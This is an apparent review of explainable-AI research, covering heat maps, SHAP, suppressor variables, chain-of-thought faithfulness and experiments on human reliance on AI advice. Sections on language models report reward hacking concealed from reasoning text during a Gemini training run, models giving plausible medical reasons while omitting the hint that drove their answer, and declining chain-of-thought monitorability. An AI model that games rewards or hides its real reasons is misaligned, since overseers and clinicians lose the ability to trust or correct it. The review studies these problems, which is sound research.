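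One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the model so that they agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. Agreement would make it harder to pick whichever explanation is convenient, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

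DeGrave's team found shortcuts in COVID-19 networks by studying many maps and then editing images to test its suspicions. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case by building shortcuts into the training data. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding the same feature to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class. A network counted as sound only if the figure was below 10 percent.

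When an X-ray contained the tag, the maps highlighted it. Maps from the networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from sound networks scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, so someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

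The false alarms count against the maps' faithfulness, because the maps highlighted something that seldom changed the sound network's answer. Other failures don't count against it, because even a perfectly faithful map of an X-ray with no tag can't show that the network would respond to one. To discover that, an auditor has to come across X-rays with tags or think of adding a tag.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

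| Participants saw | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: shortcut model | Warned: sound model | Warned: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much the output depends on an idea that a person has named in advance, such as "striped pattern". Adebayo and colleagues stress that only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. The table also shows a smaller benefit from explanations without a warning. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the shortcut model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. The explanations made people doubt the shortcut model more, but not enough to reject it.

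*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Even so, the evidence better supports using explanations to confirm a suspected shortcut than to find an unknown one.

### Important features that predict nothing

Haufe and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if every explanation were faithful. A model may need a feature unrelated to the disease because it helps correct another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

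Suppose that illness gives a true signal of +1 and health gives −1. Scanner A lowers every reading by 1 and scanner B raises it by 1, and equal numbers of ill and healthy patients go to each. The best model adds the scanner's correction to the reading, so both features have a weight of 1. SHAP, in its usual form, then gives these scores:

| Patient | Reading | Correction | Output | SHAP score of reading | SHAP score of scanner |
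|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, scanner A | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ill, scanner B | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Healthy, scanner A | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Healthy, scanner B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

For the first patient, the explanation attributes the diagnosis entirely to the scanner and not to the reading. A radiologist who knew that pneumonia networks have used hospital shortcuts would probably reject this model, although it is always right. Knowing only the scanner is no better than chance for identifying ill patients. But without it, half of the patients would have an ambiguous reading of 0, and the best possible accuracy would fall from 100 to 75 percent.

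The scanner's score is faithful in that the model's arithmetic does use the scanner. If a clerk entered scanner B for the first patient by mistake, the output would change from +1 to −1. If the patient actually moved to scanner B, however, the reading would change as well and the output would stay at +1. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Their result is mainly evidence against the common interpretation that a feature with a high score must be related to the disease.

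They list LIME, SHAP, gradients and Integrated Gradients among the affected methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used a benchmark with known right answers to confirm that many popular methods do poorly on such data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains that looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can rank first. Readable models have the same weakness. Anyone could read the two weights in this example, but they would still need to know how the scanners work to understand why the second weight is there.

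Defenders of Shapley values reply that users can choose a version to suit their purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the usual version, which fills in a missing feature with values from all patients, with one that uses only patients who match on the known features. It recommends neither for every use. For the first patient in the table, the second version would give the reading and the scanner half the credit each, because neither alone gives any information about the diagnosis, but together they determine it. This arguably describes the data better, but the scanner's score still isn't zero.

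Haufe and colleagues favour methods such as Pattern, which scores each feature by how it varies with the model's output across patients. The scanner would then score zero, which suits a scientist looking for signs of the disease but would mislead an engineer who needs to know what happens when someone enters the wrong scanner.

### How reliable the tests are

Haufe and colleagues object that testing faithfulness by erasing high-scoring features rewards methods that give suppressors high scores, since removing the scanner would make the predictions worse. Covering part of an image with a grey square may also change the output because the network has rarely trained on such pictures, rather than because the hidden part mattered.

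*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reviews attempts to get around this. In one benchmark, researchers retrained the network after removing the high-scoring pixels and found several attribution methods little better than random rankings. Researchers later showed that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the results, and developed more natural-looking replacements. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the study recommends making the network skip the hidden patches, but this is not yet common in medical imaging. Some published scores for medical heat maps may therefore reflect how researchers hid the pixels.

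In recent tests on tabular data, the faithfulness of explanations varied with the dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. On California house prices, both methods violated its faithfulness criterion by 6 percent. On wine quality, SHAP violated it by 26 percent and LIME by 20 percent. On a rank-based measure where random scores would get about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on the house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on the wine data. Both methods were thus far better than chance on both datasets, but the exact order in which they ranked features was not reliable on the wine data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no single attribution method that was best under all conditions, and suggests that software should show users how faithful their chosen method was in tests instead of fixing one method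 by convention.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria may give opposite results for the same explanation, partly because they are based on different assumptions about what the explanation means. In the fever example, SHAP passes exactly if its scores are taken to mean amounts that add up to the output. It fails if the fever's score is taken to mean that the output would fall by 0.335 without the fever, because the output would fall by 0.57. An auditor has to decide which of these meanings the doctor will rely on before testing whether the explanation is faithful.

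## Do language models state their real reasons?

A language model that writes out its reasoning seems to avoid the trouble with heat maps and feature scores. Its explanation comes in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can check against the patient's record, and doesn't require a second algorithm. The text is also part of the computation, unlike a heat map drawn after the output. The model produces one token at a time and calculates each from all the tokens before it, so a sentence about a hazy patch can affect the diagnosis that follows.

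Many developers treat a model's chain of thought as an account of how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain being faithful. Among papers on medical AI, this was true of 14 out of 35.

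A language model runs many lines of computation in parallel between one token and the next, and its written reasoning can describe only one of them. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 is 144, calculate the root and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's chain of thought and the model still answered 12.

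This allows two kinds of failure. A model may in effect settle on an answer first and then produce reasons that fit it. If a referral letter mentions suspected pneumonia, the model might repeat that diagnosis and list the fever and the hazy patch as though they had led to it. Alternatively, every step in a chain of reasoning may have contributed to the answer, but the chain may omit the deciding factor, such as lettering on the scan. Readers can sometimes see that a chain is unreliable, as when a model calculates the side of a triangle as 16 and then continues with the correct value, 13, without comment. An influence that the chain never mentions is much harder to spot.

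### Adding a hint to the question

Researchers can't list everything that influenced an answer, but they can add an influence of their own and check whether the chain mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
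3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Calculate the share of these cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint.

The method comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team wrote prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. The models' chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

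Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought isn't necessarily complete.

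Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain depended on the hint. A second, more lenient count accepted any chain with a telltale phrase, such as a reference to the professor, and passed the remaining chains to three other models. These are six of the 12 results:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint (phrases first) | Acknowledged the hint (Claude's judgement) |
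|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The size of the model made little difference, but the type of hint mattered a lot. By Claude's judgement, chains acknowledged 79.4 percent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower rates are a concern for hospitals, because patient records contain many earlier opinions.

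Faithfulness rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39 percent in the test by Chen's team and 74.8 percent in Young's, which used more explicit hints. In another study that Young cites, which used logic puzzles, the same model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's published faithfulness rate will hold for its own cases.

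Whether a doctor sees the hint mentioned also depends on which text the doctor reads. *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both compare the reasoning with the final answer. The second paper searched 10,506 changed answers for key phrases and found that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4 percent of cases. A doctor who read only the final answers would have seen the hint mentioned about a third of the time, compared with 88 percent for one who also read the reasoning.

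### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable text leaves out most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings.

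Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. The hint changes the steps the model writes, and those steps change the answer. The steps are therefore real causes of the answer, but a radiologist couldn't use them to tell whether "pneumonia" came from the scan or from the referral letter, since the chain would describe only the scan in both cases.

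The hint test may also count some answers that the hint's content did not influence. A model that is nearly undecided between two options might change its answer when any sentence is added, and sometimes it will land on the hinted option by chance. Under Young's rule, this still counts as the hint's influence. Barez and colleagues point out that a high score has limits too, because a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still contain other steps that had no effect on the answer.

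### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It then added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
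| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they accepted a plain statement from the user. The more serious problem is that two of them then gave medical reasons for the wrong answer, with almost no sign that it had come from the user. Length limits can't fully explain this, because Claude mentioned the hint most often even though the team had capped its responses at 300 tokens.

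Newer models resist at least one influence that earlier models' chains of thought did not mention. The trick that Turpin's team used in 2023 had almost no effect on them. When the correct answer in every example was B, they wrongly chose B on only 1 or 2 percent of questions.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons mattered. Each model gave up to five steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. The team blanked out one of these phrases at a time and asked again, and the answer changed in only about 10 percent of cases. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, so the removals did slightly more harm than good. They report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares the rate at which wrong answers were corrected with the rate at which right answers were spoiled, and the two groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT,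 for example, had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones.

Even the 10 percent figure is hard to interpret. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that removing one step can't show whether that step was unnecessary or repeated information found elsewhere. A patient with a fever, a cough and a hazy patch on the X-ray would still seem to have pneumonia without the cough, but a doctor could properly give all three as reasons.

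In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer. The figure was 21.2 percent for correct answers and 39.8 percent for wrong ones, which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. This pattern could also arise if the models stated their real reasons, because when many findings point to the same diagnosis, the question is easier and the loss of one finding matters less.

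The study also had a model reword each question while keeping every clinical detail, which should never change the answer. The results suggest another reason for caution.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
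| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept did. Rewording alters more of the text, so the comparison isn't exact, but some concepts may have seemed to matter only because the model's answers were unstable. Hint tests give clearer evidence about medical chains of thought because the researchers know exactly what they added.

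### When training penalises the words

Training can make a model's chain of thought less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened. The developers used a penalty to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, but they accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning as well.

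According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the course of training, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the training run by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought hacking was declining.

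In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of the hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google saw the drop in a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks at the end. But the incident shows that a hospital should ask how a developer trained a model's reasoning, as well as checking how the reasoning reads. For example, the training of Myronenko and colleagues' radiology model didn't reward it for reporting what had determined its diagnosis.

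### Reasoning too hard to do without writing

The best argument for trusting chains of thought is that models can't solve some difficult problems without them. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in a row before producing the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The chain must then contain at least some of the reasoning that produced the answer.

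This argument supports using chains to monitor AI systems for misbehaviour. In an experiment reported in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, one model watched another for reward hacking in programming tasks, and did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. A monitor can be useful if chains often reveal a problem, but a doctor has the stricter requirement that the chain for a particular patient include whatever decided the diagnosis.

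Models also need written steps for fewer problems than before. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without them. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems of about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. In the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

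In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found some of the reasons a model's chain of thought can become less useful for monitoring. Models can do more reasoning without writing it down when they are better at predicting text, or when their network's design is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make it easier to control what a chain contains. The team considers these measures imperfect, but expects chains to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

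The 40-minute figure is for mathematics problems and can't be applied directly to diagnosis. But doctors answer many diagnostic questions in far less time, and a current model may be able to answer those without writing out any reasoning. The argument from difficulty is more convincing for a long investigation that combines years of test results than for identifying pneumonia on a single X-ray.

### Reading reasons from a model's internal activity

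Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network as it works, rather than its text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls this mechanistic interpretability, as opposed to explaining a model through its individual outputs. In one method, researchers look for features, which here means patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable idea. They then trace how some features activate others until the model produces its answer. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

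Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and Barez and colleagues describe two of its cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed features for ordinary addition and others that worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup table.

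In the other case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The chain of thought looked like a normal calculation that found a cosine of 0.8 and used it to reach 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hinted answer, producing 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. A reader could have checked the cosine and found it wrong, but only the internal activity showed where the number had come from.

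A method like this could in principle show whether a diagnosis came from the patient's symptoms or from the referral letter, but for now it recovers only part of a computation. Barez and colleagues write that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, while less demanding ones give a coarse picture or show only correlations. Most methods analyse one token at a time, although a step of medical reasoning may run over several sentences. Researchers can test a graph by switching off a feature to see whether the answer changes, but switching it off may disturb other parts of the computation that use the same numbers.

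Barez and colleagues suggest using these resource-intensive methods to label a set of chains as causal or not, then training a more efficient model to recognise the difference from the text alone. It is unclear whether such a model would learn anything meaningful. Another approach is to build networks whose internal activity is easier to read, for instance by forcing most of their weights to zero. This comes close to what Rudin proposes, although a network with readable parts could still produce a chain that describes them incorrectly.

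## Do people catch more errors when they see reasons?

Even a faithful explanation prevents a mistake only if its reader notices the problem and rejects the answer. Researchers test this by giving one group a model's answers and another group the same answers with explanations, then counting how many wrong answers each group accepts. Most of these experiments use everyday tasks and people recruited online, because judges and doctors are expensive to recruit.

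### Why early results looked better than they were

Before 2021, several studies reported that people made better decisions when a model explained its answers. Bansal and colleagues looked at these studies again and found that the model would have done better still without the person. Three of their examples:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
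| Guessing someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the model is this much better than the person, anything that makes people accept its answers more often raises the joint score, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who followed the hotel-review model on a random 65 percent of reviews and judged the rest alone would get 0.65 × 87.0 + 0.35 × 51.1 = 74.4 percent right, almost the same as the people in the experiment. The participants may have been better than chance at choosing when to follow the model, but we can't tell from their score.

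### Partners of equal accuracy

To remove this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews, and people in a pilot study were right on 85 to 87 percent. The third task was 20 logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The model scored 65 percent on these and people scored 67 percent. In the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90 percent, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

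Everyone who worked with the model saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the answer, and for the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument. Some versions also gave reasons for the model's second choice, either always or only when its confidence was low.

On all three tasks, people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence did better than the model alone or people alone. On beer reviews they scored 89 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model and 82 percent for unaided people. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88 percent, and no kind of explanation made a significant difference on any task. Explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right and fell on the beer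 reviews and logic questions that it got wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation did 5 percent better than people who saw only the model's confidence. Most people judged these reviews correctly without help, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the model make obvious mistakes and became more careful.

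Accuracy stayed about the same even when the team improved the explanations by replacing LIME's highlights with phrases a researcher had picked. But 70 percent of the people who judged beer reviews with the new explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. So if a hospital asks its staff whether they find explanations useful, they could say yes even if the explanations don't help them catch more errors.

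The comparison was demanding because people can already use a model's confidence to decide when to be suspicious. Some participants said they accepted any answer above a certain confidence level, such as 85 percent. Explanations might add more when a model gives no usable confidence score.

Later evidence is mixed, with some modest gains. Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024) pooled classification experiments and found that people did better with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason. Haag's larger meta-analysis of 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), still describes the findings of individual studies as inconsistent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points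 when the AI gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. People overrode wrong advice about as often with the explanations as without them.

### When checking takes less work than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations couldn't save people much effort. Reading a beer review, for example, takes only about 17 seconds. In their account, people weigh up, mostly without realising it, whether an AI's answer is worth checking. Accepting the answer takes no effort but will sometimes be a mistake, while checking it or doing the task alone takes effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

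Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI's answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people who saw the route accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The team had expected an improvement on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so we can't tell from its account exactly how hard a task has to be before explanations help.

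The form of the explanation also mattered. A second study gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but people who read it accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawing, and about as many as those given no explanation. A third study coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

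The fourth study changed the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, someone who catches every error earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the lower reward and 10 cents more at the higher one. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. In the fifth study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

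These results are good evidence that overreliance depends on the circumstances and that designers can reduce it. They are weaker evidence for medicine or lending, because a route through a maze contains everything needed to check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a SHAP score or a few highlighted words gives only a rough idea of what a model did and may not show whether it was right.

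### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalize this point in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that an explanation helps someone decide a single case only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Two of their examples use highlighted text as the explanation.

In one example, a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so. The reader can confirm the answer by reading that one sentence. In another, a model calls a film review positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. But the reviewer then criticises the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. Because the highlighted words are positive, the reader has to go through the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong.

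Small changes to a task can make an explanation useless. A drawn route shows that a maze has a way out. But if the task is to find the closest of three exits, a route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 experimental results. By their classification, explanations let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair failed to beat the better partner. In the remaining three, the pair beat the better partner both with and without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had been published. The five successes also came mostly from trivia, reading questions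 and mazes, where people can often recognise the right answer once they see the evidence.

On this account, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's heat-map example, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. A language model could point to the right sentence even if it found "Ulm" in some unrelated way. But a faithful list of the reasons for a loan decision can't confirm that the borrower will repay. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model.

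### Wrong answers with sensible reasons

The argument for checking a model's reasons assumes that errors show up in them. The film review is a counterexample because the answer is wrong but the stated reason is accurate and relevant. A bad reason can also mislead people into rejecting a right answer, and they then have to do the whole task alone. In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a visible fault because the researchers had built one in.

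In a more realistic test using a language model, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no style questions with answers from an AI that was right half the time. The explanations were supporting details written by ChatGPT and were not presented as showing how the model had reached its answer. Some people also got links to sources.

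| Participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high figures for wrong answers are partly due to the choice of questions, which most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Explanations still made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. This fits Fok and Weld's claim, since the sources were real and mostly accurate. But people opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

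Kim and colleagues also looked for contradictions in the explanations and found them in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it didn't.

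A visible trace helped, but three quarters of the wrong explanations had no contradiction, and most people accepted the answer even when there was one. The figures are rough because they come from only three questions and the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify the wrong answers. Contradictions might be more or less common in ordinary use.

The table also shows why a total score is a poor measure of error-catching. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, one that was right more than about 75 percent of the time, they would make more right decisions with explanations alone than with sources alone, even though they would still accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

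### Making people answer first

If people skim explanations, a designer can make them think before they see one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute that would cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and explained its suggested substitutes by their carbohydrate content and flavour.

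Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions and report their results together.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
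| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but on these meals they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It also made no significant difference to the total score. People in the forcing groups were more sceptical of good suggestions too. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw the explanation immediately.

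The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. It also doesn't show that explanations caused the overreliance, because every group that saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation. But in the apartment-price experiments, too, asking people for their own estimate first removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights.

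The forcing designs had other drawbacks. People found them more complex, and they tended to do best on the AI's mistakes with the systems they liked and trusted least. The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right on the AI's mistakes rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such designs only in the few cases where they are likely to change the decision, since people might otherwise refuse to use the system.

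A more radical approach is to have people and the AI judge each case independently, then combine their judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed experiments with explained advice, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Combining independent judgments was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in the hotel-review study, where people alone were barely better than chance and had little to contribute. This approach would slow a hospital down somewhat, because someone would have to judge every case without help.

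### Trusting too much or trusting the wrong answers

Most of these experiments count every wrong model answer that a person accepts as overreliance. Fok and Weld object that this can penalise good judgement. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and a model 99.999 percent, the person should accept the model's answer when unsure, even though it will very occasionally be wrong. They would rather judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right.

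Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, develop this into a measurement. They start with the cases where the person's own answer differs from the model's, and define

reliance level = share of these cases in which the person adopts the model's answer

A person can lose accuracy by adopting the model's answer too often, too rarely, or in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 80 and are right on 76 of those. They disagree on 20, where the person is right on 10 and the model on the other 10. The person adopts the model's answer in 12 of these disagreements.

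| Strategy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the model, or never follow it | 86 |
| Choose correctly in every disagreement | 96 |
| Follow the model 12 times, in the 12 best cases | 94 |
| Follow the model 12 times, as the person actually did | 88 |

The most that the person could gain from combining the two sets of answers is 96 − 86 = 10. The two losses are fractions of this gain:

reliance loss = (96 − 94) / 10 = 0.2

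discrimination loss = (94 − 88) / 10 = 0.6

Most of the loss comes from following the model in the wrong cases. If the person followed it only 10 times but was no better at picking the cases, the score would still be about 88. A warning to trust the model less would therefore barely raise the score.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal's experiment. People followed the model too often, but nearly all of the gap between their score and the best possible score came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The best possible score assumes that someone could always have known which answer was right, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

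In the hotel-review data, by contrast, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting the person, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and the AI doing better together. People also had a smaller discrimination loss when told how accurate the model was than when shown a heat map of the words.

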